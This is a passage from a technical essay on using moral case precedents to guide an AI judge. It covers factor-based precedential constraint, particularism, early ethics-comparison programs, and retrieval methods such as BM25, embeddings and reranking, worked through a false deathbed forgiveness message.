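A *binding precedent* determines the new verdict, whereas other precedents only inform it. Horty and Bench-Capon (2012), in *A factor-based definition of precedential constraint*, start from the idea that a new decision must be consistent with how earlier decisions balanced the reasons on each side. The simplest test of this kind is the *a fortiori* rule, from the Latin for "with stronger reason". Suppose people approved a case with favoring factors $P$ despite opposing factors $D$. A new case has favoring factors $N^{+}$ and opposing factors $N^{-}$. The old case binds the new one if

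$$P \subseteq N^{+} \quad \text{and} \quad N^{-} \subseteq D$$

In words, the new case must have every factor in $P$ and no opposing factor outside $D$. The reasons for approval are then at least as strong as in the precedent, so rejecting the new case would contradict the old decision. For a rejected precedent, the factors for and against approval swap roles.

The one factor in favor of the forgiveness message is that it comforts a person in distress. The two factors against it are that it states a falsehood and that it attributes words to someone who didn't say them. The table applies the rule to the three stored cases.

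| Case | Factors supporting the verdict | Factors against the verdict | Why the case doesn't bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, approved | Comforts a person in distress | None | The target states a falsehood |
| B, approved | Comforts a person in distress; the listener will keep forgetting the truth | States a falsehood | The target puts words in another person's mouth, and the father's memory is sound |
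| C, rejected | States a falsehood; puts words in another person's mouth; the speaker gains money | Comforts a person in distress | The user gains nothing |

No case in the bank binds the judge, who can decide either way. Suppose the bank also contained an approved case in which an officer falsely tells a dead soldier's mother that her son spoke of her at the end. The officer's statement offers the same comfort and the same kind of falsehood as the forgiveness message, and it also invents someone's words. That case would require the judge to approve the forgiveness message.

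One could object that the soldier is dead, while the estranged son is alive and never agreed to the words. If the maintainers list this difference as another opposing factor, the officer's case no longer binds, so the rule's result depends on their list of factors even though the rule itself is exact.

Recorded reasons can also change the result. Horty and Bench-Capon develop a *reason model*, in which the deciders may rest their verdict on only some of the factors that support it. A later case then needs only those factors, not all of $P$. If people rejected case C partly because the speaker gained money, which the target lacks, case C doesn't bind the target. But if their stated reason was that nobody should invent another person's forgiveness, the money is irrelevant and case C forces a rejection. The target also has the falsehood and the invented words, and its only opposing factor, comfort,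 was present in case C too. If the bank stores the facts and the verdict without the reasons, the judge can't tell which of these applies.

When no precedent binds the judge, Horty and Bench-Capon warn against deciding by the number of differences, because one factor can outweigh several and the number of factors partly reflects how the analyst divided up the facts. Here, case B differs from the target in two relevant ways and case C in only one, which seems to favor rejection. But if the analyst split the speaker's gain into greed and harm to the other heirs, each case would differ in two ways.

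Factors also leave out degree, such as whether a lie gained the speaker a wristwatch or a house. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2021) describe how researchers came to recognize this problem, since some aspects of a case can favor a side to a greater or lesser extent. One remedy is to include the amount in the comparison, so that approval of a lie that gained the speaker $50 extends only to lies that gained $50 or less. In *Dimensions and Precedential Constraint*, Bench-Capon and Atkinson argue that this complication is unnecessary. They would settle questions of degree earlier, when deciding which factors a case has. Someone would have to decide how large a gain must be to count, but the a fortiori rule could stay the same. For a case bank, this keeps the comparison easy to check, but small errors near the cutoff can determine whether a precedent binds.

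Assigning factors is difficult even in law. According to Horty and Bench-Capon, judges rarely mention factors explicitly, and analysts working on trade secrets had to supplement the decisions with legal treatises. They add that the work may be somewhat subjective. People building a bank of moral cases have no agreed treatise to consult.

### Facts that change sides

The a fortiori rule assumes that a factor always favors the same side, which *particularists* deny. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argues that a fact can count for an action in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. In one of his examples, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but not if they stole it from a library. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* cites Dancy's 1993 work on powerful arguments against the claim that principles must underlie every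 moral truth.

The father's relief counts in favor of the message in the target case, but it may count against it in case C, the other deathbed case, where the fraud works only because that relief leads him to change his will. A program that lists comfort as a factor for approval in both cases would treat a more comforting fraud as more acceptable.

Horty and Bench-Capon discuss a simpler example from the legal theorist Henry Prakken, in which hot weather favors jogging and wet weather counts against it, but weather that is both hot and wet favors it. They treat "hot", "wet" and "hot and wet" as three factors derived from two facts. Maintainers could likewise list "comfort used to obtain money" as a separate factor against approval. The rule then works again, because each factor favors only one side.

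Accounting for combinations of facts is difficult because there are so many. Twenty facts form 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in all. Most won't matter, but people have to notice the ones that do, and they may notice only after a precedent has led to a bad verdict.

Particularism is therefore a stronger objection to binding precedents than to precedents that only inform the judge. If a fact that counts in favor of an act in one case might count against it in another, it is risky to let an old verdict force a new one. The judge can still use a precedent to notice something that could matter, such as a hidden financial motive, and then work out whether it matters in the new case. Particularists can accept that use, but they can't consistently accept any fixed list of factors as a complete account of similarity.

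### Programs that compared ethics cases

TRUTH-TELLER, built by Bruce McLaren and Ashley, addressed whether to tell the truth, the question raised by the forgiveness message. It took two dilemmas as input, each a structured description of the people involved, their relationships, the possible actions and the reasons for each action. The program had about 80 types of relationship and organized reasons under four headings taken from the philosopher Sissela Bok's work on lying: fairness, veracity, producing benefit and avoiding harm.

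In one comparison, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of transaction the client needs. Terry, a Little League coach, discovers halfway through the season that the star player is three months over the age limit. TRUTH-TELLER compared the dilemmas in four phases.

1. It matched similar reasons. The client's right to know and the other teams' right to a fair game both fell under fairness. Terry's wish to set an example of honesty for children had no counterpart in Victor's case.
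2. It judged how strong each reason was. Fairness was stronger for Victor, because a lawyer owes a client a high degree of trust.
3. It selected the similarities and differences to emphasize.
4. It wrote the comparison in English, with arguments that each man had the stronger reason to tell the truth.

The program counted one reason as stronger than another if the consequences were more critical. Otherwise, the reason had to be stronger on at least one quality, such as trust, duty or altruism, and weaker on none. Like the a fortiori rule, this avoids weighing one quality against another, so some pairs of reasons have no ranking. The program could also flag poor comparisons, as it did for Victor and Josh, whom a murderer asks for the address of an intended victim. It reported that their dilemmas were hard to compare because only Josh's involved a threat to life.

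Five professional ethicists graded the comparisons from 1 to 10, as they would grade undergraduates' short answers. They first saw the program's comparisons of 20 randomly selected pairs of cases, mixed with two comparisons written by people, without knowing which were which. They then graded, as a set, five of the program's comparisons between Victor's case and other cases.

| Comparisons | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
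|---|---|---|---|
| 20 by the program | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| 2 by people | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |
| 5 by the program, all involving Victor | 6.7 | 6.9 | 7.0 |

Two of the program's comparisons scored higher on all three measures than one of the human comparisons. There were only two human texts, each about a different pair of cases, so the gap between people and the program is a rough estimate. McLaren and Ashley described the program as somewhat successful. The ethicists often questioned its abstract matches, such as treating professional status and financial gain as the same kind of reason because both produce benefit. They could object in the same way to an AI judge that compared dementia with approaching death under a broad heading.

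TRUTH-TELLER compared cases it was given, while McLaren's later program, SIROCCO, retrieved relevant principles and past cases for a new problem in engineering ethics. *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics* (McLaren, 2003) starts from the difficulty of defining a broad principle well enough to apply it by deduction. Experts get around this by connecting the principle to particular facts when they explain their decisions. SIROCCO stored those connections, which together gave the principle meaning through its applications. For example, a principle about protecting the public would be stored with a record of the situations in which experts had relied on it.

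To test whether the connections helped, McLaren compared SIROCCO with a version that lacked them. The full program was better at predicting which principles and cases were relevant, and it beat a program that searched the full text. These results support the idea that past decisions help specify vague principles. However, McLaren tested only what the program retrieved, not whether anyone reached a better verdict by using it.

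Both programs needed structured descriptions of cases, which language models can now help produce. *ProEthica* (Rauch and Weber, 2026) describes a system that builds on SIROCCO's approach. A language model extracts nine kinds of information from a case, including people's roles, their obligations, their actions and the principles involved. For one case about an engineer's use of AI, it extracted more than 130 items, which a user reviewed and corrected along the way.

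A follow-up, *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (Rauch and Weber, 2027), tested retrieval on 119 engineering cases. Comparing the components separately recovered the precedents that the cases cited at 3 to 8 times the rate of random selection. That could still be a low success rate. If random selection found 2% of the cited precedents, for example, eight times that rate would be 16%. The method also beat one that compared embeddings of whole sections. This result is more useful because it suggests that separating roles, actions and principles captures relationships that overall textual similarity misses. Separating them also lets a user see which components made two cases match.

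### The circularity objection

All these methods require someone to choose the features that matter, and the choice can determine the verdict. Hatalis, Christou and Kondapalli (2025), in *Review of Case-Based Reasoning for LLM Agents*, give a common formula for the similarity between a new problem $q$ and a stored case $c$:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q, c) = \sum_j w_j \, \mathrm{sim}_j(q_j, c_j)$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}_j$ measures how well the two cases match on feature $j$, and $w_j$ is the weight of that feature. Suppose the only features are the content of the message and the speaker's motive. Case C matches the target on content alone, and case B on motive alone. If content has a weight of 0.6 and motive 0.4, the nearest precedent is case C, a rejection. With the weights swapped, the nearest precedent is case B, an approval.

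The natural way to justify giving motive more weight is to appeal to a principle, perhaps that deceiving people for gain is worse than deceiving them out of kindness. But a judge that already has this principle can apply it directly to the message, and a judge without it has no basis for choosing between the precedents, so the cases seem to add nothing. The maintainers adopted them because "be honest" and "be kind" were too vague, but "similar" is vague in the same way.

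Legal philosophers have debated a version of this problem for decades. In *Common-Law Judicial Reasoning and Analogy*, Rigoni (2014) argues that the standard criticisms of reasoning by analogy apply at least as well to theories that judges strictly follow rules, and that those theories also leave out the practice of distinguishing cases. Similarly, an AI judge with a rule against lying for gain must still decide whether a daughter who lies has gained if her father's relief ends a family quarrel. So written principles don't avoid the problem, though this doesn't explain how using cases would solve it.

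People can agree on a case without agreeing on a theory. Caputo draws on Cass Sunstein's account of law as reasoning by analogy, in which such *incompletely theorized agreements* are central. Three people might all reject case C, one because it is dishonest, one because it exploits a dying man and one because it cheats the other heirs. The stored verdict then contains information that no agreed principle would have supplied.

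That reply works for case C but is weaker when the judge extends the verdict to a new case. The person who objected to dishonesty will also reject the forgiveness message. The other two may approve it, because it exploits nobody and cheats no heirs. All three agreed on the verdict in the precedent but disagreed about which of its features mattered, and the disagreement shows only in the new case. Agreement on a verdict without a shared theory is most useful when the new case is so close to the old one that everyone's reasons still apply.

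One could also deny that every analogy depends on a hidden principle. *Two Unreceived Views about Reasoning and Argument* argues that some analogies support a conclusion without being deductive arguments. It also mentions the philosopher John Wisdom's claim that reasoning from case to case is more fundamental to human thought than deduction or induction. A person may see that the officer's lie and the forgiveness message deserve the same verdict before they can state a rule that covers both. This weakens the objection's assumption that the principle must come first. It is less reassuring about an AI judge, because a reviewer can't easily tell whether the judge has noticed a morally important likeness or merely responded to similar wording.

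*Reflective equilibrium*, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls, accepts the circle and tries to make it useful. People start with tentative principles and verdicts, and when the two conflict, they revise whichever seems less secure. In a case bank, maintainers can use the a fortiori rule to find these conflicts. Suppose people approve the officer's lie but reject a nurse's false report that a patient's estranged wife sends her love. If both cases have the same recorded factors, the rule requires approving the nurse's lie too. Either one verdict is mistaken or the list of factors omits something, such as whether the person quoted is alive and could object. If people accept the new factor, maintainers can add it and check the other cases again. Verdicts have then helped determine which features are relevant, just as features help determine verdicts.

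The process of reflective equilibrium may not settle. Horty and Bench-Capon note that researchers rarely find a theory that explains every decision in a substantial collection of legal cases. Maintainers could remove every conflict by adding ever finer factors, but eventually each case would be unique and no precedent would bind a new one. Two groups that begin with different verdicts could also end with different lists, each consistent, so consistency alone doesn't make a list correct. Reflective equilibrium still lets maintainers improve a feature list without first agreeing on a complete moral theory.

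Even when the list of features is fixed, cases can show how to weigh them. *An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, a program for one type of medical dilemma. It used three *prima facie* duties, which hold unless a stronger duty outweighs them. These could combine in 18 ways. Anderson and colleagues report that four training cases were enough for the program to form a decision principle covering the rest. The designers had already decided which duties were relevant, so the program used the cases only to learn which duty should prevail.

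Cases do add information to principles such as "be honest" and "be kind", which identify falsehood and comfort as relevant but don't rank them. Comfort matters more in case B, where the listener will keep forgetting the truth, but less in case C, where the speaker profits. However, MedEthEx had only 18 combinations to cover, and open-ended moral questions have far more.

The objection still holds for features that nobody has listed. Adjusting the weights on falsehood, comfort and gain will never reveal that the father has time to phone his son. Someone has to notice that fact and see that it matters, as the legal experts did for the factors in the Case Repositories workshops. Until then, a comparison based on the list will leave out this difference between the father and the driver trapped in the wreckage.

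## Computing similarity and fetching the nearest cases

To search a case bank, a program has to score how similar two cases are. Lawyers can rely on indexes that experts build by hand, which record details such as the jurisdiction, the circumstances and the kind of evidence. *Case Law Grounding* (2023) points out that other fields usually have no such index, and uses general-purpose text embeddings instead. Embeddings take little effort to produce, but they measure how similar the texts are, and two nearly identical texts can differ in the one fact that decides the case. Researchers have tested search methods mostly on court judgments and general text, and very little on moral cases.

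### Matching words

BM25 is a keyword score from the 1990s that is still in wide use. Its input is the words of the target and of each stored case. For every word $t$ in the target that also appears in case $d$, it adds

$$\mathrm{IDF}(t) \cdot \frac{f(t,d)\,(k_1 + 1)}{f(t,d) + k_1\left(1 - b + b\,\frac{|d|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f(t,d)$ counts how often the word occurs in the case, $|d|$ is the length of the case, $L$ is the average length in the bank, and $k_1$ and $b$ are constants. The fraction grows as the word repeats but levels off, and it is smaller for long cases because they contain more words by chance. The first term, inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. In a bank of 1,000 cases, a match on a word found in ten of them counts nearly three times as much as a match on a word found in 200. The score has no upper limit.

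BM25 does not count "lied" and "pretended" as a match. Even so, *LLM-based Embedders for Prior Case Retrieval* (2025) concludes from COLIEE, an annual competition in legal search, that BM25 is hard to beat on long documents. COLIEE documents are typically between 4,000 and 10,000 words long, according to *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025* (2025). *Section-Weighted Hybrid Approach for Legal Case Retrieval* (Arulanandam and de Silva, 2026) lists results for 7,348 Canadian cases, in which BM25 placed 45.1% of the relevant cases in its first 100 results, compared with 31.1% for the general language encoder BERT and 46.0% for SAILER, an encoder designed for legal search. Entries in a moral case bank are much shorter, so BM25 may have less of an advantage there.

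### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding model takes one text and outputs a list of numbers, often a thousand or so. Developers commonly train it on pairs of texts, moving the lists for related texts closer together and those for unrelated texts further apart. A search then compares the target's list $u$ with each stored list $v$ by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

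Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. The program embeds the stored cases once and saves the results, so each search requires only one new embedding and some fast arithmetic. *MOKA* (2023) used this kind of search on moral text, fetching the three nearest scenarios from a labeled bank for each input. One scenario in the bank, enjoying life with one's family, was labeled morally good.

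Suppose an embedding model scores the three stored cases for similarity to the forgiveness message and gives 0.91 to case C (the same lie, told to change a will), 0.76 to case A (the truthful farewell letter) and 0.64 to case B (the dementia case). Cases C and A rank highest because they also involve a dying father and a message to him. Case B uses different vocabulary because it involves a carer, a widow and a nursing routine. If the system retrieved only two cases, the judge would receive C and A but not B, the only approved lie in the bank.

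### Small edits that change the verdict

Two cases can also have nearly identical embeddings even when one reverses the other. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a deployed check that treated a rewritten instruction as unchanged if its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.60. One rewrite changed an instruction from withholding a study drug to administering it, yet its similarity to the original was 0.9608. The check passed all 15 faithful rewrites, but it also passed all 56 whose meaning Frias had altered, including ones that weakened "must" to "should" or changed a quantity.

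Part of the cause is that changing one word can reverse a sentence, while restating it faithfully replaces most of the words. In Frias's examples, a reversal had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original (shared words divided by all the words in either), and a full restatement had about 0.06. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal overlap, the two best of nine embedding configurations gave the paraphrase the higher score in 79% to 90% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. Good embeddings therefore contain some information about reversals, but differences in wording usually outweigh it. The test used only ten examples of each type per task, all short software or clinical instructions.

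NevIR is a larger test that uses general text. Each item has two documents that differ only in a negation, and two queries, one matching each document. A search method succeeds only if it ranks the right document first for both queries, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) reports that a simple keyword score succeeded on 2.0% of items, OpenAI's larger embedding model on 22.6%, and the best embedding model tested on 39.0%. Scores fall below chance when a method ranks the same document first for both queries, which happens if it mostly ignores the negation.

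*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) traces the problem to how embedding models learn a word's meaning from the words around it, since "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" appear in similar contexts. Its remedy is to train the models further on contrasting examples written by a language model. Such training can damage ordinary search, as the title of *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) indicates. When van den Elsen and colleagues trained one embedding model on NevIR and kept the version that handled negation best, it succeeded on 50.1% of items but scored only 0.06 on a general search test, where 1 means a relevant result always comes first. A version chosen to balance both goals scored 48.9% and 0.20.

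The evidence from moral text is less direct. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, made small changes to moral dilemmas, such as replacing a group of hostages with "your family". In a survey of 132 people, changing personal relationships in this way made the rule-breaking option 12 percentage points more popular on average. The researchers also rewrote some of the original dilemmas in more neutral terms. These rewrites had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to the originals, compared with 0.27 for random pairs. This suggests that embeddings would also rate the versions that shifted people's choices as near-duplicates, but the 0.90 figure doesn't cover those versions. None of these studies measured consent or motive separately.

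Training embeddings on human moral labels may help with broader distinctions. In *Morality is Non-Binary*, Park, Liscio and Murukannaiah (2024) used about 35,000 tweets that annotators had labeled with themes such as care, harm, loyalty and betrayal. Training with the labels produced distinct clusters for the themes, while training on the same tweets without labels produced none. But responses that share a theme can deserve different verdicts. A comforting truth and a comforting lie could both count as care, and judging the forgiveness message depends on telling them apart.

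### Extracting the facts before matching

Another remedy is to compare facts extracted from the cases as well as their prose. A language model reads each case and fills in the same fields, such as who speaks, what is false, who gains and whether anyone consented. *GLIER* (2026) describes a system that infers the possible charges and their legal elements before it ranks criminal cases. In one example, the system reads a story about men who smashed up a restaurant and injured two diners, and extracts elements including a joint intentional act and an armed brawl. Another case might share those elements without mentioning a restaurant.

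Arulanandam and de Silva measured what this approach gains in law. Their system works in two stages.

1. A language model divides every judgment into facts, issues, decision and reasoning.
2. BM25 and an embedding search each rank the whole documents. The system merges the two lists by giving each case $1/(60 + \text{rank})$ points per list. A case ranked tenth on both lists gets 0.0286 points and so beats one ranked first and fortieth, which gets 0.0264.
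3. For the cases that remain, the system compares facts with facts, reasoning with reasoning and so on, using both BM25 and cosine similarity.
4. It rescales the two kinds of score to the same average and spread, then adds them with weights tuned on example searches.

The first two steps produce the candidates, and the last two rank them. The rescaling is necessary because BM25 scores have no upper limit and would otherwise dominate the sum. Removing the rescaling lowered the share of searches with a relevant first result by about 1.6 percentage points.

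In 312 searches over 1,500 cases, the first result was relevant 30.5% of the time with the full system and 26.3% with BM25 alone, a difference of 13 searches. But the full system found only 36.4% of the relevant cases in its first ten results, compared with 39.0% for BM25. The researchers tuned the weights on this smaller collection, which may inflate the full system's results. On the larger collection of 7,348 cases, the full system did better than BM25 in the first ten results (20.3% against 17.6%) but worse in the first 100 (35.0% against 45.1%). Facets therefore helped more with the top of the list than with finding every relevant case.

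A moral judge may gain less, because the case it is labeling has no decision or reasoning yet, and those two fields carried 64% of the weight in the tuned system's embedding comparison. The closest evidence from ethics is the engineering study described earlier, in which comparing extracted components worked better than comparing embeddings of whole sections.

For the forgiveness message, the extracted facts can be the factors from the a fortiori comparison. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) defines a case as a set of factors $F$ and an outcome $o$. The target has no outcome, so the search uses only the factors. One simple measure divides the number of shared factors by the number that appear in either case:

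$$\mathrm{overlap}(T, C) = \frac{|F_T \cap F_C|}{|F_T \cup F_C|}$$

The target's three factors are the comfort, the falsehood and the invented words. Case B shares the first two, and the two cases have four distinct factors between them, so the overlap is 2/4. The table averages this overlap with the made-up text scores.

| Case | Text similarity (invented) | Factor overlap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
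| C, lie to change a will | 0.91 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 0.83 |
| B, dementia | 0.64 | 2/4 = 0.50 | 0.57 |
| A, truthful letter | 0.76 | 1/3 = 0.33 | 0.55 |

Case B moves ahead of case A because it shares more of the morally relevant facts. A search for two cases now returns the approved lie and the rejected one. Case A returns to second place if text similarity makes up more than about 58% of the total weight. Counting the speaker's gain four times as much as any other factor would lower case C's overlap to 0.43 and its average to 0.67, but case C would still rank first.

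Extraction can introduce its own errors. If the user never mentions money, the model should record the motive as unknown rather than assume the user gains nothing. Otherwise, a fraudulent request with a hidden purpose would look just like a kind one.

### Reading both cases together

An embedding model processes the target and each stored case separately, so no step compares their motives. A *cross-encoder* takes both texts as a single input and scores how relevant one is to the other. A general language model can do a similar job by ranking a list of candidates against the target. Both methods are too slow for a whole bank, since a cross-encoder would have to run 10,000 times per target to search 10,000 cases. Developers therefore use a fast search to fetch perhaps 50 candidates and *rerank* only those, which means reranking can't recover a case that the first search missed.

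On NevIR, reading the texts together helped a lot. The best cross-encoder succeeded on 65.2% of items, GPT-4o on 70.1% and o3-mini on 77.3%, while people succeed on all of them. Small language models did much worse, with one 1.5-billion-parameter model succeeding on only 11.4%. These models date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may well do better.

A language model can still miss a morally decisive word. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, asked people and older models to rate 30 moral sentences and slightly reworded versions on a scale from −4 to 4. People rated cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" at −2.94 and doing so "to shave him" at 0.48. GPT-4o-mini rated them −3.90 and −3.82. Across all sentences, rewording changed people's ratings by 2.20 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. The models rated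 each sentence without comparing it to its counterpart, so a reranker that receives both versions may detect more of these differences. Developers can also instruct a reranker to list the morally relevant differences before it orders the cases.

### Training the retriever on the judge's results

A retriever can also learn which examples help a judge. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) trains one for reward models that score responses in the Indian languages Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and Odia. The models had little training data in these languages, so the retriever fetches labeled examples from related languages with more data, such as Hindi and Bengali. It is trained on responses already labeled good or bad.

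1. For each response and its prompt, the retriever fetches the 25 nearest good examples and the 25 nearest bad ones.
2. The system forms all 625 pairs of one good and one bad example.
3. It places each pair in the reward model's prompt and records the score that the model gives the response.
4. It selects the pair that produced the highest score for a good response, or the lowest score for a bad one.
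5. It adjusts the retriever's embeddings to rank that pair first.

If $a$ is the prompt with its response and $\tilde{e}$ is the selected pair, the last step minimizes

$$-\log \frac{e^{\mathrm{sim}(a, \tilde{e})}}{\sum_{e} e^{\mathrm{sim}(a, e)}}$$

where the sum covers all 625 pairs and $\mathrm{sim}$ is the retriever's similarity score. The loss is small when the selected pair scores well above the others.

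Ghosal and colleagues then tested how often a reward model gave the better of two responses the higher score. The table shows results for one safety dataset and an eight-billion-parameter reward model, averaged across the four languages.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 52.1% |
| Random | 50.8% |
| Nearest by BM25 | 51.9% |
| Nearest by ordinary embeddings | 55.7% |
| Chosen by EPR, an earlier trained retriever | 57.8% |
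| Chosen by Relic | 68.2% |

Ordinary similarity search barely helped, and on another dataset it lowered accuracy in Santali from 61.0% to 54.7%. Relic's lead over EPR overstates the benefit of its training method, because Relic also had the examples from related languages. When a retriever trained only for relevance had them too, it averaged 64.1% to Relic's 68.1%, so the new training method accounts for about four points of the ten-point lead.

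The datasets were translations of existing collections about safety and helpfulness, and the researchers didn't train a policy on the resulting scores. In a moral case bank, this method would favor precedents that move the judge toward the recorded verdicts. That is useful if the verdicts are sound, but if they are mistaken, the retriever would learn to find cases that support the mistakes. The training also doesn't directly reward moral similarity, so a reviewer may find it hard to explain why a case was worth fetching.

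### What to put in the query

Searching by prompt alone finds cases with similar requests. Including the response in the search finds cases where the conduct was similar too. Class-RAG, Meta's moderation classifier, can search by prompt alone because it labels prompts, but a judge that labels responses usually needs to search by both.

In the earlier group of eight replies to the forgiveness request, six are lies and two are truthful. A search by prompt returns the same precedents for all eight, so the truthful letter in case A is as likely to appear beside a lie as beside an honest reply. If the query also includes the response, the search can return deceptive precedents for the lies and truthful ones for the honest replies. The judge's prompt then contains different cases for competing replies, which can affect the rewards.

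The response alone is not enough, because the drafted message is just an affectionate note about forgiveness. Only the prompt reveals that the son has not forgiven his father. If the draft runs to 300 words and the prompt to 30, a single embedding of both may mostly reflect the draft. One solution is to embed them separately and combine the scores:

$$s = \lambda \cos(p, p') + (1 - \lambda) \cos(r, r')$$

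Here $p$ and $r$ are the embeddings of the target's prompt and response, $p'$ and $r'$ are those of the stored case, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of the prompt. A language model can also summarize the conduct in one sentence, such as "The user falsely tells a dying father that his son forgives him", and the search can use that summary instead. Relic searches with the prompt and response together, but Ghosal and colleagues didn't compare this with searching by prompt alone.

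### Testing a retriever

The usual test is *recall at k*, the share of relevant cases that appear in the first $k$ results. If experts consider cases B and C relevant to the forgiveness message, recall at 2 is 1/2 for the text-only ranking and 2/2 for the combined ranking.

In law, researchers can use citations in place of new expert labels. COLIEE counts an earlier case as relevant if it supports the decision in the target case. *UK-PRBENCH* (2026) is stricter and tests whether a search finds the exact paragraph that a judgment cites. *Fenced Citation-Context Retrieval for Case Law* (2026) warns that citations favor well-known cases and cases from higher courts, and a retriever tuned to citations can inherit that bias.

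Moral cases rarely cite one another, so people have to judge which ones are relevant. Verheyen and Peterson (2020) collected moral similarity judgments on ten technology and engineering cases from 475 students of engineering ethics. They found that moral principles corresponded to regions in a space built from these judgments. Critics of the approach consider such judgments underspecified and subjective. Asking experts which stored cases would help them decide the target case is more specific than asking which are similar. Ten cases form only 45 pairs, but 1,000 cases form 499,500, too many for experts to judge. They can instead judge the top results of several different retrievers, though this leaves out any relevant case that every retriever missed.

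A retriever can have high recall and still fail when a small edit reverses the verdict, so it also needs a test with near-identical cases that have opposite verdicts. Frias's design compares each original case with four variants, which separates the effect of the verdict from the effect of the wording. In one example, the original is "The user reads a friend's diary with her permission", which people approve of.

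| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | The user reads a friend's journal with her permission | A woman hands over her private notebook and asks someone she trusts to look through it |
| Opposite verdict | The user reads a friend's diary without her permission | Someone secretly goes through pages that a woman had hidden |

Within each column, the same-verdict variant should score higher. Comparing across columns is misleading. When Frias compared only reversed-verdict variants with close wording against same-verdict variants with different wording, every reversed-verdict variant scored higher in 13 of 18 tests. These included tests of embeddings that did reasonably well when the wording was matched.

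The retriever doesn't have to exclude the opposite case, because a rejected case that differs from the target only in consent can be very useful if the judge notices the difference. The serious failure is returning that case instead of the matching one. Developers can test for this as NevIR does, with two targets and two stored cases, counting a success only when each target retrieves its own counterpart first. Schröder and colleagues' sentences could supply some of the pairs. For example, people rated campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners at 2.60 and campaigning to release rightfully convicted ones at −1.35.

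People who didn't build the retriever should write some of the test pairs. Frias tried to repair the faulty check by accounting for word overlap. The repaired version averaged 75% accuracy across altered and faithful instructions in the project's own test set, but only 53% on examples from a separate writing session.

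## Selecting precedents and deciding how far they bind

Even a good retriever fetches cases that don't apply to the target. For the forgiveness message, both text similarity and factor overlap rank case C first, although the speaker in that case wanted an inheritance. Before the judge can use the results, someone has to decide which cases count, what to do when they conflict, and whether the judge may depart from them. Quan Ze Chen and Amy Zhang tested one way of making these decisions in *Case Law Grounding*, a 2023 preprint published in 2025.

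### From retrieved cases to a verdict

Their method has three steps.

1. **Retrieval.** An embedding search fetches the 15 past cases closest to the target.
2. **Selection.** The decision-maker marks each case as a precedent or as not applying. A case is a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision. It doesn't apply if a critical difference undermines the argument for the old decision, even if the outcome might end up the same.
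3. **Decision.** A program adopts the most common verdict among the selected precedents. If there is a tie, the precedent closest to the target decides.

Chen and Zhang built one version for people and another for GPT-4 Turbo. In the GPT-4 Turbo version, each call gave the model the target, one retrieved case and that case's stored verdict, and asked only whether the case was a precedent. The model never gave its own verdict on the target. This makes decisions easy to audit, because a reviewer can see which cases produced each verdict. But it requires many calls, and labeling the eight replies to the forgiveness request would take 120.

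If the stored verdicts are visible during selection, a model already inclined to label the forgiveness message wrong can mark the rejected cases as precedents and dismiss the approved ones. The precedents then justify its label without having influenced it. Developers could hide the verdicts until selection is complete. Separate calls also prevent the model from comparing the retrieved cases with each other. Reading cases B and C together can reveal that the speaker's motive may matter, which is harder to notice from either case alone.

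### Results in five groups

Chen and Zhang compared this method with written rules on two tasks. In the first, the decision-maker chose whether to keep or remove comments from three Reddit forums, and the correct answer was what the forum's moderators had done. In the second, the decision-maker rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5, and the correct answer was the average rating from one of two groups. One group had often seen toxic content online but had never been its target, while the other had both seen it and been its target. The written rules were the forums' published guidelines and the instructions given to the original toxicity raters. The human decision-makers were 35 Reddit users and 60 crowd workers, recruited to match each group.

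The table shows how many percentage points more accurate decisions were with precedents than with rules.

| Group | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, seen but not targeted | 16.7 (p = 0.010) | 23.6 (p = 0.004) |
| Toxicity, seen and targeted | 19.1 (p = 0.019) | 20.8 (p = 0.006) |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 (p = 0.045) | 23.9 (p = 0.011) |
| r/Games | 16.0 (p = 0.029) | 32.9 (p = 0.006) |
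| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (p = 0.721) | 10.6 (p = 0.229) |

In these samples, people judged only 10 comments from r/Coronavirus, 20 from r/Games and 30 from r/AmItheAsshole. Chen and Zhang then ran the model alone on additional cases, including a third toxicity group, and found significant accuracy gains in every group. The gains were 13.6 to 24.8 points in the toxicity groups, 30.0 in r/Games, 13.3 in r/AmItheAsshole and 9.2 in r/Coronavirus. The small sample may therefore partly explain why r/AmItheAsshole showed no effect at first, and the first r/Coronavirus figure was probably too high.

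The r/AmItheAsshole task was to predict whether moderators kept a comment, not to decide who was wrong, even though the forum looks like the best match for a moral case bank because its users describe personal conflicts and ask whether they were in the wrong. Chen and Zhang suggest that some of the forum's long, detailed comments led the search to pick up irrelevant similarities, and that other details could make even a relevant precedent point to the wrong verdict. Both problems could also affect moral dilemmas.

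### How many cases to fetch

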